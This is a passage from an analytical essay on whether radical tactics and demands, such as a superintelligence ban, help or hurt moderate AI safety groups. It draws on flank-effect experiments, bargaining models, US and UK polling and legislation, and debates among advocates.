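Researchers agree much more about how extreme tactics affect the groups that use them. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, two of whom also worked on the two-by-two experiments, describe an "activist's dilemma" in which tactics that win publicity tend to lose public support. Their working paper, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, covers three experiments on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests. In all three, extreme tactics reduced support because people identified less with the movement. *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support for social movements* (Dolan, 2020) reports that the tactics alienated existing supporters of the cause as well as neutral observers.

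Feinberg and his colleagues count inflammatory rhetoric as an extreme tactic, along with blocking traffic and damaging property. This makes an AI safety group's agenda harder to separate from its tactics. People may react to a speaker who calls AI researchers murderers as they would to a blockade, even if she is only asking for a treaty.

Researchers have more recently asked whether the public also turns against the cause, and outside France they have mostly found that it does not. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes experiments that Nylund and colleagues ran with 178 Australian students and 511 British adults. In the second experiment, people who read about extreme climate protests thought less of the activists but were more concerned about climate change, and more inclined to act on it, than people who read about moderate protests.

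*How Confrontational Protest Shapes Public Opinion* (Schürmann) found that in Germany, reading about ordinary demonstrations made people more sympathetic to the climate movement, while reading about blockades and attacks on artworks made them less so. Sympathy fell mainly among left-leaning people, as right-leaning people had little to lose. Support for climate policy did not change. *Worth the Risk?* (Joly, Wagner and Carstens, 2025) likewise found that people disliked mass obstruction, but that it had no significant effect on support for the activists' goals.

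These results could be consistent with the French one. The French study had 8,001 participants, so it could detect a drop in policy support that smaller experiments would miss. French opinion may also differ from opinion elsewhere. The worst result for policy support in these experiments comes from damage to infrastructure, which no established AI safety group advocates.

All the studies so far concern causes that most people have known about for years, such as climate change and animal welfare. Social Change Lab thinks a positive flank effect may work best for large movements, where the public can easily tell radical groups from moderate ones. AI safety is a much smaller movement, and few voters could name two organisations in it, let alone say which is more extreme. One of the lab's researchers argued in reply to a reader that on issues with little public support, most people have no view,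 and radical tactics push them to form one. If so, radicals would have more influence in a young movement, and the climate results would be a poor guide to whether that influence helps or harms it.

The table lists the studies that measured support for a moderate group. Only Simpson and colleagues varied the agenda.

| Study | Design | Sample | Type of radicalism | Result for the moderates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
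| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | Randomised, two-by-two | 1,116, United States | Tactics and agenda | Tactics: gain of 0.14 standard deviations. Agenda: no significant change |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | Randomised, two-by-two, preregistered | 1,656, United States | Tactics and agenda | Tactics: gain of 0.14. Agenda: no significant change |
| Social Change Lab | Same people surveyed before and after real protests | 1,415, Britain | Tactics | Very small gain, no greater willingness to act |
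| Dasch and colleagues, campus food | Randomised, preregistered | 485, Britain | Tactics | Gain of 0.50 |
| Dasch and colleagues, fracking | Randomised, preregistered | 455, United States | Tactics | Gain of 0.16, not significant; the radicals lost support |
| Kane | Randomised, repeat of the campus food experiment | 127, United States | Tactics | Difference of 0.03, not significant |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | Randomised, preregistered | 8,001, France | Tactics | No gain; support for climate policy fell |

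## What can moderates, radicals and opponents do to change the result?

In survey experiments such as those by Simpson and colleagues, the groups cannot react to one another. In real politics, moderates can disown the radicals, opponents can insist that moderates and radicals are the same, and a radical group can grow until it speaks for the whole movement.

### Disowning the radicals

The preprint *They're going too far* reports a preregistered experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, none of them activists, on radical tactics in the climate movement, such as vandalism. A radical flank raised support for a moderate group only when the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals' actions rather than endorsing them. Respondents saw moderates who distanced themselves as less radical and identified with them more.

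Few moderate groups would endorse vandalism, so they usually choose between condemning it and keeping quiet. In experiments by Simpson and colleagues, moderates gained a little support without commenting, but nobody had asked them to. A reporter who asks a group whether it condemns a blockade will treat silence as an answer.

Distancing can also be aimed at politicians, as it was in the Texas campaign described in *Are You One of Those Women?*.

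Disowning an agenda is harder than disowning a tactic. A group that wants AI audits can condemn vandalism, and nearly everyone in AI safety will agree. To disown a proposed ban on superintelligence, it has to say that the ban is a bad idea, which some of its own staff may not believe. It could take no position, but a hostile senator would ask why.

### Tying moderates to radicals

Opponents can look for connections between moderates and radicals, and they can usually find some. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron, Neale and Rao, 2016) mentions PETA, the animal rights organisation. Its critics alleged in congressional hearings that it supported a magazine affiliated with the more militant Animal Liberation Front and had paid the legal fees of a bomber linked to the front. PETA's website said that it tried not to condemn what other groups did for animals as long as nobody was harmed, which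 probably weakened its defence.

Opponents can also easily use shared donors to link moderates to radicals. In 2013 the Tides Foundation gave money both to the Rainforest Action Network, which runs aggressive campaigns against companies, and to the Environmental Defense Fund, which works with them. Opponents can use staff who move between organisations, and open letters that both groups have signed, in the same way.

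An opponent who wants to link agendas has to argue that the small demand leads to the large one, for instance by citing MIRI's gradual route to a treaty. Some scholars expect radicals to give politicians and regulators who want to resist change a convenient straw man, according to Walton College's *The Business and Politics of Radical Protest*, which discusses research by Grandy and Hiatt.

### Paying for peace

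An opponent who thinks the alternative is worse may give in to moderates without liking them any better. Baron and colleagues built a formal model of this with two companies and two activist groups. The confrontational group threatens each company with a damaging campaign. The cooperative group will endorse one company, and its endorsement protects that company from the campaign, so the companies compete for it by offering to improve their practices.

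Call the value of the endorsement r and the damage from the campaign h. A company that wins with an offer of x ends up with r − x, and a company that loses ends up with −h. Each company keeps raising its offer until the two outcomes are equally good, which happens when x = r + h. Every extra dollar of threatened damage therefore adds a dollar to what the cooperative group can obtain. (Offers are lower if the companies are unsure which of them the group prefers.)

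Baron and colleagues then had people on Mechanical Turk play these roles in an invented dispute over internet privacy, and got 837 usable responses. The endorsement was worth $20. The campaign would do $30 of damage, or more if the cooperative group helped pay for it. About two-thirds of the 161 people playing the cooperative group chose to contribute, and companies offered more when the threatened damage was higher. But the researchers had excluded anyone who lowered an offer as the damage rose, reasoning that they had probably misunderstood the game. These exclusions partly guarantee that offers rose with the damage. The researchers say the experiment was meant to measure behaviour, not to test their theory.

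The cooperative group gained because companies feared the campaign, and it didn't need to look moderate by contrast with the confrontational group. Participants' opinions of how extreme the groups were made little difference. These results concern radical tactics rather than radical demands, because both groups wanted the same privacy protections but the confrontational one threatened to hack the companies.

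In the model, the endorsement protects a company completely, but some of the paper's own examples fit this less well. The office supplier Staples worked with Greenpeace on protecting forests, and the Rainforest Action Network still protested at its shops. McDonald's was working with PETA when the Animal Rights Militia attacked two of its California restaurants in 2004.

The model also leaves out the risk that moderates will be linked to radicals. Its recommended strategy is for moderates or their donors to fund the radicals, which PETA's critics accused PETA of doing.

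### An example with numbers

The same reasoning can apply to a law and to a radical agenda. Suppose, with invented numbers, that compulsory audits would cost an AI company 3 and a ban on superintelligence would cost it 10. If refusing audits leads to a ban with probability p, refusing costs the company 10p on average. It should accept audits when 10p is more than 3, so when p is above 0.3.

Suppose there is a probability q that a ban comes even after the company accepts audits. Accepting then costs the company 3 if there is no ban and 10 if there is, for an expected cost of 3 + 7q. The company should accept only if p is above 0.3 + 0.7q. If q is 0.2, the threshold rises from 0.3 to 0.44.

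| Chance of a ban if the company refuses audits (p) | Chance of a ban if it accepts them (q) | Average cost of refusing | Average cost of accepting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | Refuse |
| 0.4 | 0 | 4 | 3 | Accept |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 4 | 4.4 | Refuse |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 4 | 5.8 | Refuse |

A radical demand puts pressure on a company only if the company thinks the demand might be met. That is a problem for advocates of a ban on superintelligence, since MIRI concedes that the political will for its proposed treaty does not exist. But even a proposal with no chance of passing can make audits look mild by contrast.

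Asking for more does not always increase the pressure on the company. A harsher ban that would cost it 30 needs only a 10 per cent chance of passing to make audits worth accepting. But if the harsher version cuts the chance of any ban from 35 per cent to 5, the expected cost of refusing falls from 3.5 to 1.5, and the company has no reason to accept audits.

Moderates also need to be able to offer companies relief from the radicals' demands. If accepting audits does not reduce the chance of a ban, even a likely ban gives a company no reason to accept them. Belgioioso and colleagues' finding that terrorism helped only campaigns with a central leadership is consistent with this, although it concerns violent tactics. No one in AI safety has that kind of authority. An audit group cannot promise that MIRI will stop asking for a treaty. When a MIRI researcher tells Congress that audits are nowhere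 near enough, the audit bill looks mild, but companies also learn that passing it will not end the demands for stricter rules. A settlement may even make the rest of the movement more radical, because satisfied moderates leave.

Moderates benefit from contrast with the radicals if they are visibly separate from them, but they can promise an end to the conflict only if they have some influence over them. They might escape this dilemma by arguing that audits make a ban less likely whatever the radicals do, because audits might prevent a disaster, which is probably the most likely cause of a ban.

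### What a large demand tells an opponent

In disputes between states, larger demands can make a state seem more determined to fight for a better outcome, according to Trager's *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* (2013). This holds in his model when both sides share the benefits of avoiding a conflict, but not in an ultimatum game, where one side makes a single offer that the other can only take or leave. Sechser stresses in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* that demanding larger concessions makes war more likely.

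AI safety advocates are unlike the states in either model. A state that demands a province can send an army to take it or settle for half. Campaigners for a ban can't impose one by force, and the people who would settle for audits belong to other organisations.

*Moderating Conflicts with Radical Hardliners*, by Klose and Gratton, comes closer to the AI dispute because it models a moderate faction with hardliners on either side. In some circumstances, the outcome is more moderate when the hardliners are more radical, because the moderates have more to lose and so try harder. Someone who dislikes both a ban and an unregulated race might similarly work harder for an audit bill as the two extremes move further apart. However, the model is about civil conflict, and AI policy groups can't coerce other factions as its moderates can.

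### Small flanks and large ones

A radical flank may help a movement while the flank is weak but harm it once the flank is strong. *Strength in Weakness*, a paper for the Middle East Studies Association, argues this from the case of Israeli settlers in the West Bank, who were radical in both agenda and tactics. It says that a weak flank makes the movement's centre look moderate and allows a good cop/bad cop routine, while a strong one damages the movement's credibility, muddles its message and provokes a backlash. According to the paper, weak flanks helped Israel gain control of territory from 1967 to 1983 and again after 1997, but a strong flank damaged the settlers' reputation, election prospects and geographical spread between 1990 and 1996.

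The comparison usefully follows one movement over time, with much the same people and ideas. But much else changed in those years. In 1992 the Israeli government promised not to build new settlements, and the Oslo Accords with the Palestinians followed. The settlers might have done badly in that period whatever kind of flank they had.

*How Human Boundaries Become State Borders* (Krause and Eiran, 2018) seems to be a later, published version of the argument, since the cases, data and reasoning match. It compares settlements that radical settlers started with those the government started, but does not repeat the test of strong flanks against weak ones. So a full published study supports the claim that weak flanks can help, but the claim that strong ones hurt has much less support.

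Krause and Eiran count 123 settlements that radical settlers started without permission and 106 that the state planned. The totals depend on how one counts 46 settlements that began as military outposts, which Krause and Eiran attribute to the state. The unauthorised settlements were the first in seven of ten Palestinian districts and lay deeper in the West Bank on average. In 1968, for instance, a rabbi asked to hold a Passover meal in a Hebron hotel for one night, and his group then announced that it was staying. The government had been unwilling to approve a settlement in Hebron but was also unwilling to evict the group, and it later authorised a settlement next to the city.

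This worked because keeping something is easier than getting it. Krause and Eiran describe it as a shift from compelling the government to act to deterring it from acting. AI safety advocates cannot copy the method, because nobody can quietly put a halt to AI training into effect. AI companies are better placed to use it, because once millions of people rely on a product, a government that wants to stop it has to take it away from them.

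Krause and Eiran define a flank as small and outside government. By that definition, "defund the police" stopped being a flank demand in Minneapolis once most of the city council had taken it up. Stop AI clearly qualifies as a flank. It is less clear whether the campaign against superintelligence does, because it has many more supporters. Moderates may struggle to look like the centre of the movement if most people know it only for the proposed ban on superintelligence.

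A radical flank should therefore stay small if it wants to create a contrast with moderates, but it has to look capable of winning if it wants to frighten companies into accepting audits. A small flank could do both only if the threat came from elsewhere, such as a public already angry about AI.

### Why legislators may react differently

Experiments on radical flanks mostly recruit members of the public. The participants' answers matter to legislators, who want to be re-elected, but legislators and their staff probably judge an audit bill differently from the public.

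A legislator's aide may have one meeting on AI in a given month, among dozens on farming and hospitals, and may not remember afterwards which visitors wanted audits and which wanted a ban.

Aides cannot check most of what visitors tell them about AI, so they look at who else supports the bill, whether the group has been reliable before, and whether the companies take it seriously. A moderate group can lose its next meeting because an ally has embarrassed a senator, even if the public has never heard of either organisation. The contrast with radical groups may still help it with a senator who is tired of being told to ban superintelligence.

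A lobbyist for organised opponents may also tell a legislator, before she meets either group, that the two have the same donors. She knows that her next election opponent could repeat this claim in an advertisement, so she may vote against audits even if she privately thinks they are quite different from a ban.

### Provoking the other side

In the bargaining example, the company could also counter-mobilise against the radicals instead of accepting audits or risking a ban. If the chance of a ban is 0.4 and lobbying that costs the company 1 would cut it to 0.1, the expected cost of lobbying is 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2, compared with 3 for accepting audits and 4 for doing nothing. The radicals' threat would then lead the company to lobby rather than accept audits.

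If a company builds a lobby to stop a ban, the lobby may well remain after the threat of a ban has passed. Hiring staff, finding donors and getting to know legislators are expensive at the start, and a company might not bother if it faced only an audit rule. Once it has the lobby, it can use the same people against audits for very little extra money.

Companies also find it easier to unite against a ban than against audits. Audits might suit a large developer that already has a compliance department and hurt a small rival that doesn't, so companies would disagree about them. A ban on superintelligence would threaten every company trying to build it.

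Companies under pressure can also adopt their own standards instead of fighting. When activists who supported one set of forestry standards put pressure on the American timber industry, it wrote its own. After the Rainforest Action Network targeted Citigroup over the projects it financed, the bank and three others adopted the Equator Principles, and a decade later 80 banks in 34 countries had done so. Baron and colleagues treat such cases as successes for activist pressure, and in a sense they are. But the companies chose the rules, and a legislator who sees an industry adopt its own standards may decide that an audit bill is unnecessary.

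Companies can also gain by moving early. In the privacy experiment, 69 per cent of the people playing the cooperative group chose to work with the company that already had a basic privacy policy, although the two companies' offers were the same on average. An AI company that volunteers for a modest audit might persuade moderates to focus on its competitors.

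## How far from accepted opinion are an AI pause and a superintelligence ban?

Contrast works only on people who find the larger demand extreme. American polls suggest that most voters already like the idea of banning superintelligence, at least when a pollster explains it first. If so, the ban can't do much to make audits look mild to them. Pollsters ask about policies, not about how people campaign for them, so these polls cover only radical demands.

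### The 64 per cent

In October 2025, three days before it released its statement calling for a prohibition, the Future of Life Institute published its own survey. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reported that 64 per cent of American adults opposed developing superhuman AI, at least until it is proven safe and controllable. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, that total combines the 30 per cent who said "never" with the 34 per cent who said only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe, and neither answer refers to a law.

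The polling firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October. Before answering, respondents read a description of superhuman AI, which is included in the full results, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). They read that such systems could "outmaneuver human organizations" and might arrive within months or weeks of expert-level AI, and that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics extreme risks. They then rated a list of benefits and a list of risks, including human extinction. This material is fairly balanced, but by the end respondents had probably thought about superintelligence for longer than most voters ever have.

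Respondents could support several approaches to AI at once. Slow, heavily regulated development got 73 per cent support, and an "immediate pause" until the technology is proven safe got 64 per cent. Among people who work in AI or machine learning, heavy regulation was the most popular approach, yet 52 per cent supported unrestricted development, so at least a few must have supported both. Some respondents who supported a pause may likewise have supported approaches that conflict with it.

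Other pollsters have found majorities of a similar size. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* surveyed 1,509 adults. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) presented the institute's demand, almost word for word, to 1,004 likely voters. Data for Progress, a progressive firm, polled more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill announced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, as reported in Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

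| Poll | Proposal | For | Against | Neither or not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, 30 July–4 August 2025 | A "temporary pause" on AI "that can outperform humans at most tasks", until stronger regulations are in place | 67% | 16% | 17% |
| Future of Life Institute, 29 September–5 October 2025 | Develop superhuman AI never, or only once it is confirmed to be safe and controllable | 64% | 16% | 20% |
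| Future of Life Institute, 19–20 February 2026 | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it | 69% | 9% | 24% |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently | 68% | 25% | 7% |

### What the wording does

Small changes in a question can move these numbers by several points. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reworded a YouGov question about a pause in more neutral terms and told respondents that other technology leaders disagreed. It estimated that 51 per cent of adults would support a pause and 25 per cent would oppose it. YouGov had found 60 per cent support and 21 per cent opposition, even in a version that included a short case against a pause.

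Verasight's question introduced the pause with "Some experts have proposed", which lends it some authority, and then gave no reason to oppose it. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 poll asked people how far they agreed with a list of principles, a format that tends to produce agreement. The prohibition was still less popular than other items on the list. Forty-five per cent strongly agreed with it and 24 per cent weren't sure, while 69 per cent strongly agreed that operators must be able to shut powerful systems down promptly and 14 per cent weren't sure.

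Pollsters more often ask whether people would accept slower progress in return for safety. In 2025 Gallup, working with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness, found that 80 per cent wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9 per cent preferred speed. Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) reports that 54 per cent of 2,000 adults chose more government oversight even if it slowed progress, 23 per cent chose faster progress, and 23 per cent were unsure. Gallup asked about keeping rules and Demand Progress about adding oversight, which probably explains some of the gap in support.

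Undecided respondents also explain some of the difference between the polls. Without them, the figures are 90 per cent for Gallup and 70 for Demand Progress. In a Harris poll reported in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), whose published results had no undecided category, 77 per cent wanted companies to go slowly and get AI right the first time. A sponsor's interests do not always predict the result. Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group that presumably wanted a high figure for oversight, got the lowest of the three.

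Competition with China does not seem to change the answer much. Balara (2025) reports that 8 in 10 registered voters in a Fox News poll preferred a careful approach over moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China.

A YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September found that Americans wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Later that month, an AP-NORC poll found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace was about right and 8 per cent thought it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). The share saying "too fast" was 76 per cent among Democrats and 54 per cent among Republicans (Pointer, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, 2026).

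The CBS result and the 68 per cent in the Data for Progress poll come from the same month, and both can be right, because someone can want chatbots to improve more slowly and superintelligence never to exist. Campaigners encourage this distinction. Andrea Miotti, who runs the British campaign group ControlAI, insists that a ban is "not about AI in general" (Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*). The distinction is harder to keep in practice, because MIRI's staff think that enforcing such a ban would require halting all large training runs. Pollsters have mostly asked about the ban's purpose, not about enforcement measures such as inspectors in data centres.

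### When milder rules are on offer

One poll asked the same people about a ban and about milder rules. The AI Policy Institute, which researches public opinion on AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 and published the results as *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Respondents came from online panels that people choose to join, and the margin of error was 4.2 points. The institute made them choose between pairs of policies:

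- mandatory safety standards beat no regulation by 78 per cent to 8;
- a ban beat no regulation by 63 per cent to 17;
- mandatory standards beat a ban by 66 per cent to 21.

The ban in these questions would temporarily prohibit all systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, which would in effect halt frontier AI. Of the people who preferred this ban to no regulation, at most a third (21 of 63) could also have preferred it to standards. The AI Policy Institute reads this support as a rejection of unregulated AI more than a call for prohibition. Answers to its questions on data centres fit that reading, with 57 per cent willing to ban a local data centre if the alternative had no AI rules, compared with 38 per cent if the alternative included guardrails.

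Supporters of a ban could fairly object to how the pollster described the standards, which included guardrails to prevent AI from being used to make bioweapons or from evading human control. If, as MIRI believes, nobody knows how to build guardrails that keep AI under human control, voters were choosing between a ban and something that does not exist. Eighty-two per cent of the same respondents agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, and many of them presumably thought that the standards would ensure this.

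The poll is the closest thing to a test of the popular version of the Overton window on AI, but the institute reports no comparison between people who had just considered a ban and people who had not. The results therefore don't show whether considering a ban made standards more attractive.

### How much voters care

Politicians lose votes over issues that voters care about, and polls like these barely measure how much voters care. People give an opinion on superintelligence because someone has asked them for one. Even which age group is more concerned depends on the question. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 41 per cent of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73 per cent of those aged 65 and over. In the AP-NORC poll, under-30s were more likely than older people to say that AI was moving too fast.

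In the midterm elections of November 2026, voters did get a chance to act on AI, but mostly on data centres. Landes (2026) reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that about 45 local ballot measures concerned data centres, and that about 33 restrictive ones passed. The main worries were electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. A member of Congress could reasonably conclude that she can lose votes over data centres, but the results don't show whether the same is true of superintelligence. None of these pollsters measured how much support a candidate would lose by backing a ban.

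### Legislators

A few legislators now openly back the maximal demands. On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the House of Commons to prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". ControlAI drafted it. The bill defines superintelligence as AI able to cause serious damage to British security by getting round or overpowering the human authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). It would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the inputs that could help someone build such a system.

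Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and seek an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that they included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. They came from the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National parties. The group is hardly a fringe, but it makes up only about 5 per cent of the two houses' 1,400 or so members. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Backbenchers' bills rarely become law without government support, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted that this one would get little further than its second reading, scheduled for 13 November.

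Sobel also chairs Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. Within a week of his bill, the committee called for a much milder law, with a single AI regulator, compulsory transparency and stricter duties for riskier systems (LBC's *UK 'ill-euipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI*). Sobel therefore has both a radical agenda and a moderate one, which helps anyone who wants to argue that regulation leads to a ban. Oddly, on 18 November, ten weeks after Sobel introduced his bill for a ban, the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake was still preparing to lead what Davies (2026) describes as the first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI (*Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*).

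In the US Congress, Sanders and Casar have introduced companion bills, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538. They would pause work on systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal review process is running, set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence and permanently ban superintelligence. Violators could spend up to 20 years in prison. The compute threshold is the one PauseAI proposed in 2024, so a volunteer group's number has reached the Senate. (The EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament approved in 2024, uses the same number, but there it leads to duties such as testing models and reporting serious incidents.)

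Both bills were still in committee in November, when the Democrats won control of both chambers and Representative Yassamin Ansari called for the same three measures. The bills will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. In the Data for Progress poll, 63 per cent of Republican voters supported the proposal, but its lead sponsors are a Democrat and a left-wing independent. Miotti says that ControlAI has shown its own draft to congressional offices in both parties. He also quotes Vice President Vance telling AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop".

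### What governments will consider

The Trump administration relies on voluntary commitments, and the president has dismissed calls for more regulation because he does not want to lose ground to China. The British government has gone further. On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a committee of MPs that the world was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human control. The next day, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* set out four guardrails: people must be able to step in when AI goes wrong, developers must report risks and incidents, independent experts must be able to check them, and AI must serve the public. Burnham wants other countries to agree to these guardrails at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027.

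The diagnosis is one that a campaigner for a ban might give, but the remedies are close to the audits and disclosure rules that moderates ask for, and none of them is a prohibition. Earlier in the autumn, the government had also rejected the idea of a "kill switch" for AI models, although the first guardrail comes close to one. In the AI Policy Institute's American poll, a guaranteed off switch was the most popular idea, with 86 per cent in favour.

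### Radical to whom?

In Overton's model, politicians should be able to back a policy that two-thirds of voters support. Most still avoid this one, which fits Clay Shirky's view that politicians will discuss less than the public wants to hear. They may also think the support is shallow, and the 66 to 21 defeat for a ban gives them some reason to.

In the same poll, voters preferred compulsory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 per cent to 22, almost exactly the margin by which they preferred standards to a ban. Although the voluntary approach is White House policy and a halt is stuck in committee, the two are about equally far from the option voters favour.

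So the same demand can seem radical to one audience and moderate to another. A lobbyist for AI companies may call compulsory audits radical, while most voters would find it stranger to have no compulsory rules. A call to ban superintelligence may sound sensible on local radio but extreme in a minister's office.

This also limits how far experiments on radical agendas apply to AI. Participants in the animal rights experiment by Simpson and colleagues gave little support to the group with the radical agenda, while a superintelligence ban has much more public support. Contrast and assimilation are therefore more likely among officials, whom nobody has tested, than among voters. Moderates who disown the ban may reassure a minister, but they will also be rejecting something most voters tell pollsters they want.

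## What do AI safety advocates say for and against asking for the maximum?

AI safety advocates have argued among themselves for years about whether to ask for a halt or a ban. They argue about what works, but also about honesty, because some of the people who ask governments for audits would privately like a halt. Most of the debate takes place in newsletters and on two websites, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. (Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, and they provide much of the funding and staff for AI safety.) Nearly all of the debate concerns radical demands rather than radical tactics, and most of the evidence is what people remember from meetings.

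### Winning a little at a time

In 2024 Trevor Levin, who works on AI governance, told fellow advocates that they relied too much on the metaphor of the Overton window. Nobody closes a window by accident while trying to open it, so people who use the metaphor tend to forget, he said, that an extreme proposal can make its supporters, their allies and their other ideas look unreasonable. He preferred the metaphor of a ratchet, which turns only one way, because a small law does some good in itself, is hard to reverse, and leaves less to ask for next time. As far as he could see, the most effective people in Washington worked this way. Officials have very little time for any one subject, and he thought they judged proposals largely by who was credible and who agreed.

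Levin asked for systematic evidence on either side but mostly received accounts of personal experience. One reader who had spent a long time in Washington pointed out that the few bills Congress still passes tend to be either very ambitious, like the Inflation Reduction Act, or huge must-pass packages that pick up many small provisions. The reader concluded that big requests do better. But the packages suit Levin's approach, since they could include a reporting rule for AI developers but not a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

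Another advocate, Akash, had asked roughly 20 to 40 policymakers what annoyed them about meetings. None mentioned radical ideas. The closest complaint was about visitors who could not understand why their proposal was stuck in a committee. Akash concluded that advocates lose credibility by being uninformed or rude, or by having nothing specific to request. He also warned that companies opposed to regulation will call almost any rule extreme, so a group that dropped everything its opponents called extreme would soon have nothing left to ask for.

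Akash's survey has obvious weaknesses. Few people tell a guest that his ideas are too radical, and what annoys an official in a meeting may not make a senator vote against a bill. But Akash did ask officials, which none of the experiments on radical flanks did.

Levin replied that radical ideas are harder to explain well and usually harder to carry out. Amending the export control law, for example, is a modest request that follows a familiar procedure, while a new agency to license training runs sounds radical and would also have to be created by Congress. He pointed to the farm lobby as a model, since it quietly makes friends with everybody and collects subsidies worth tens of billions of dollars a year. He accepted some of Akash's examples of boldness that had worked, such as the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, in which scientists and company heads called reducing the risk of extinction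 from AI a global priority. But that statement warned of a danger without calling for drastic action, and he thought demanding a halt was very different.

Levin's best example was the executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023. One provision required developers to report information about their most capable models. This seemingly minor requirement would give some government office the legal authority to ask for such information and staff who knew how to read it. A later administration could expand that office instead of creating a new one. Levin thought this would not have happened if advocates had only ever asked for their ideal policy.

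President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Levin could fairly say that the problem was this kind of small win, since an executive order is much easier to undo than a statute. California's SB 53, which is a statute, may last longer. But a president who dislikes a policy can cancel it even if no radical flank has given him a reason to.

Levin conceded that his approach needs time. If dangerous AI is about three years away, there is no time to build on small wins, and he would rather take "a 2% shot" at a policy that would work. With five years, he would still accept a small gain in 2024 and a little more in 2026. So Levin and people who ask for a ban disagree partly about how fast AI is improving, which studies of social movements can't settle.

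### Saying all of it

Connor Leahy, who co-founded the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author called Gabe had heard AI safety people, investors and politicians give a less comfortable reason for making small requests. These people thought it would be great if progress towards human-level AI stopped, but did not believe it could. They avoided outright lies, but asked for what seemed feasible and kept quiet about the rest, because they thought voicing an extreme belief would make them less credible on the feasible part.

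Nate Soares of MIRI thinks this caution is a mistake even as a tactic. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) described a dinner with an elected official where he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity and that this could start in as little as three years.

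His other evidence came from the book he was about to publish with Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most people who worked in AI declined to comment, however, and so did most elected officials. None of the members of Congress who praised the book in private would do so in public. Soares was encouraged by the private praise, but a legislator who agrees with a ban and is afraid to say so is exactly what Overton's model predicts for a policy outside the window. (The post was also partly a request for advance orders.)

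Soares and his friends disagree most sharply about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised its drafters to say plainly that AI could cause human extinction and that preventing this would require strong, enforceable rules. One of them later told him that the veto proved him wrong, because the bill had been slightly too controversial and a weaker one might have become law.

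Soares drew the opposite conclusion. He noted that Senator Ted Cruz and JD Vance talked about AI as if it were any young industry, warning that regulation would help China or protect established companies from competition. They had not understood that anyone was worried about extinction. He thought the bill had encouraged this misunderstanding, because people who expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual safety reports, and listeners notice when something is "fishy". He admitted that he and his friend had each read the veto as support for what they already believed.

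A reader replied that a stricter SB 1047 would have been easier to attack and asked who would have switched to supporting it, since the AI companies and investors who had lobbied against the bill would not have. Soares answered that he had wanted a bill openly about extinction, not the same bill with more restrictions. He recalled telling the drafters that his version was less likely to pass but would do more for public debate, though he acknowledged that hindsight might have made his recollection more favorable to him.

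Soares claims that a maximal SB 1047 would have persuaded more people of the danger. This is Lehman's version of the Overton window, which does not rely on contrast. He does not claim that a maximal bill would have been a better way to get SB 1047's rules, which concedes a good deal. His argument offers little to someone who wants reporting rules for their own sake.

Another reader objected to Soares's advice to talk about the danger as if it were obvious. The reader argued that when a speaker treats a contested claim as obvious, listeners wonder whether the speaker thinks they are stupid, and they feel less free to ask for reasons. Soares agreed that it helps to know what the listener believes. He said that by courage he meant naming the main problem, which people can do politely while working with a senator on whatever they agree about.

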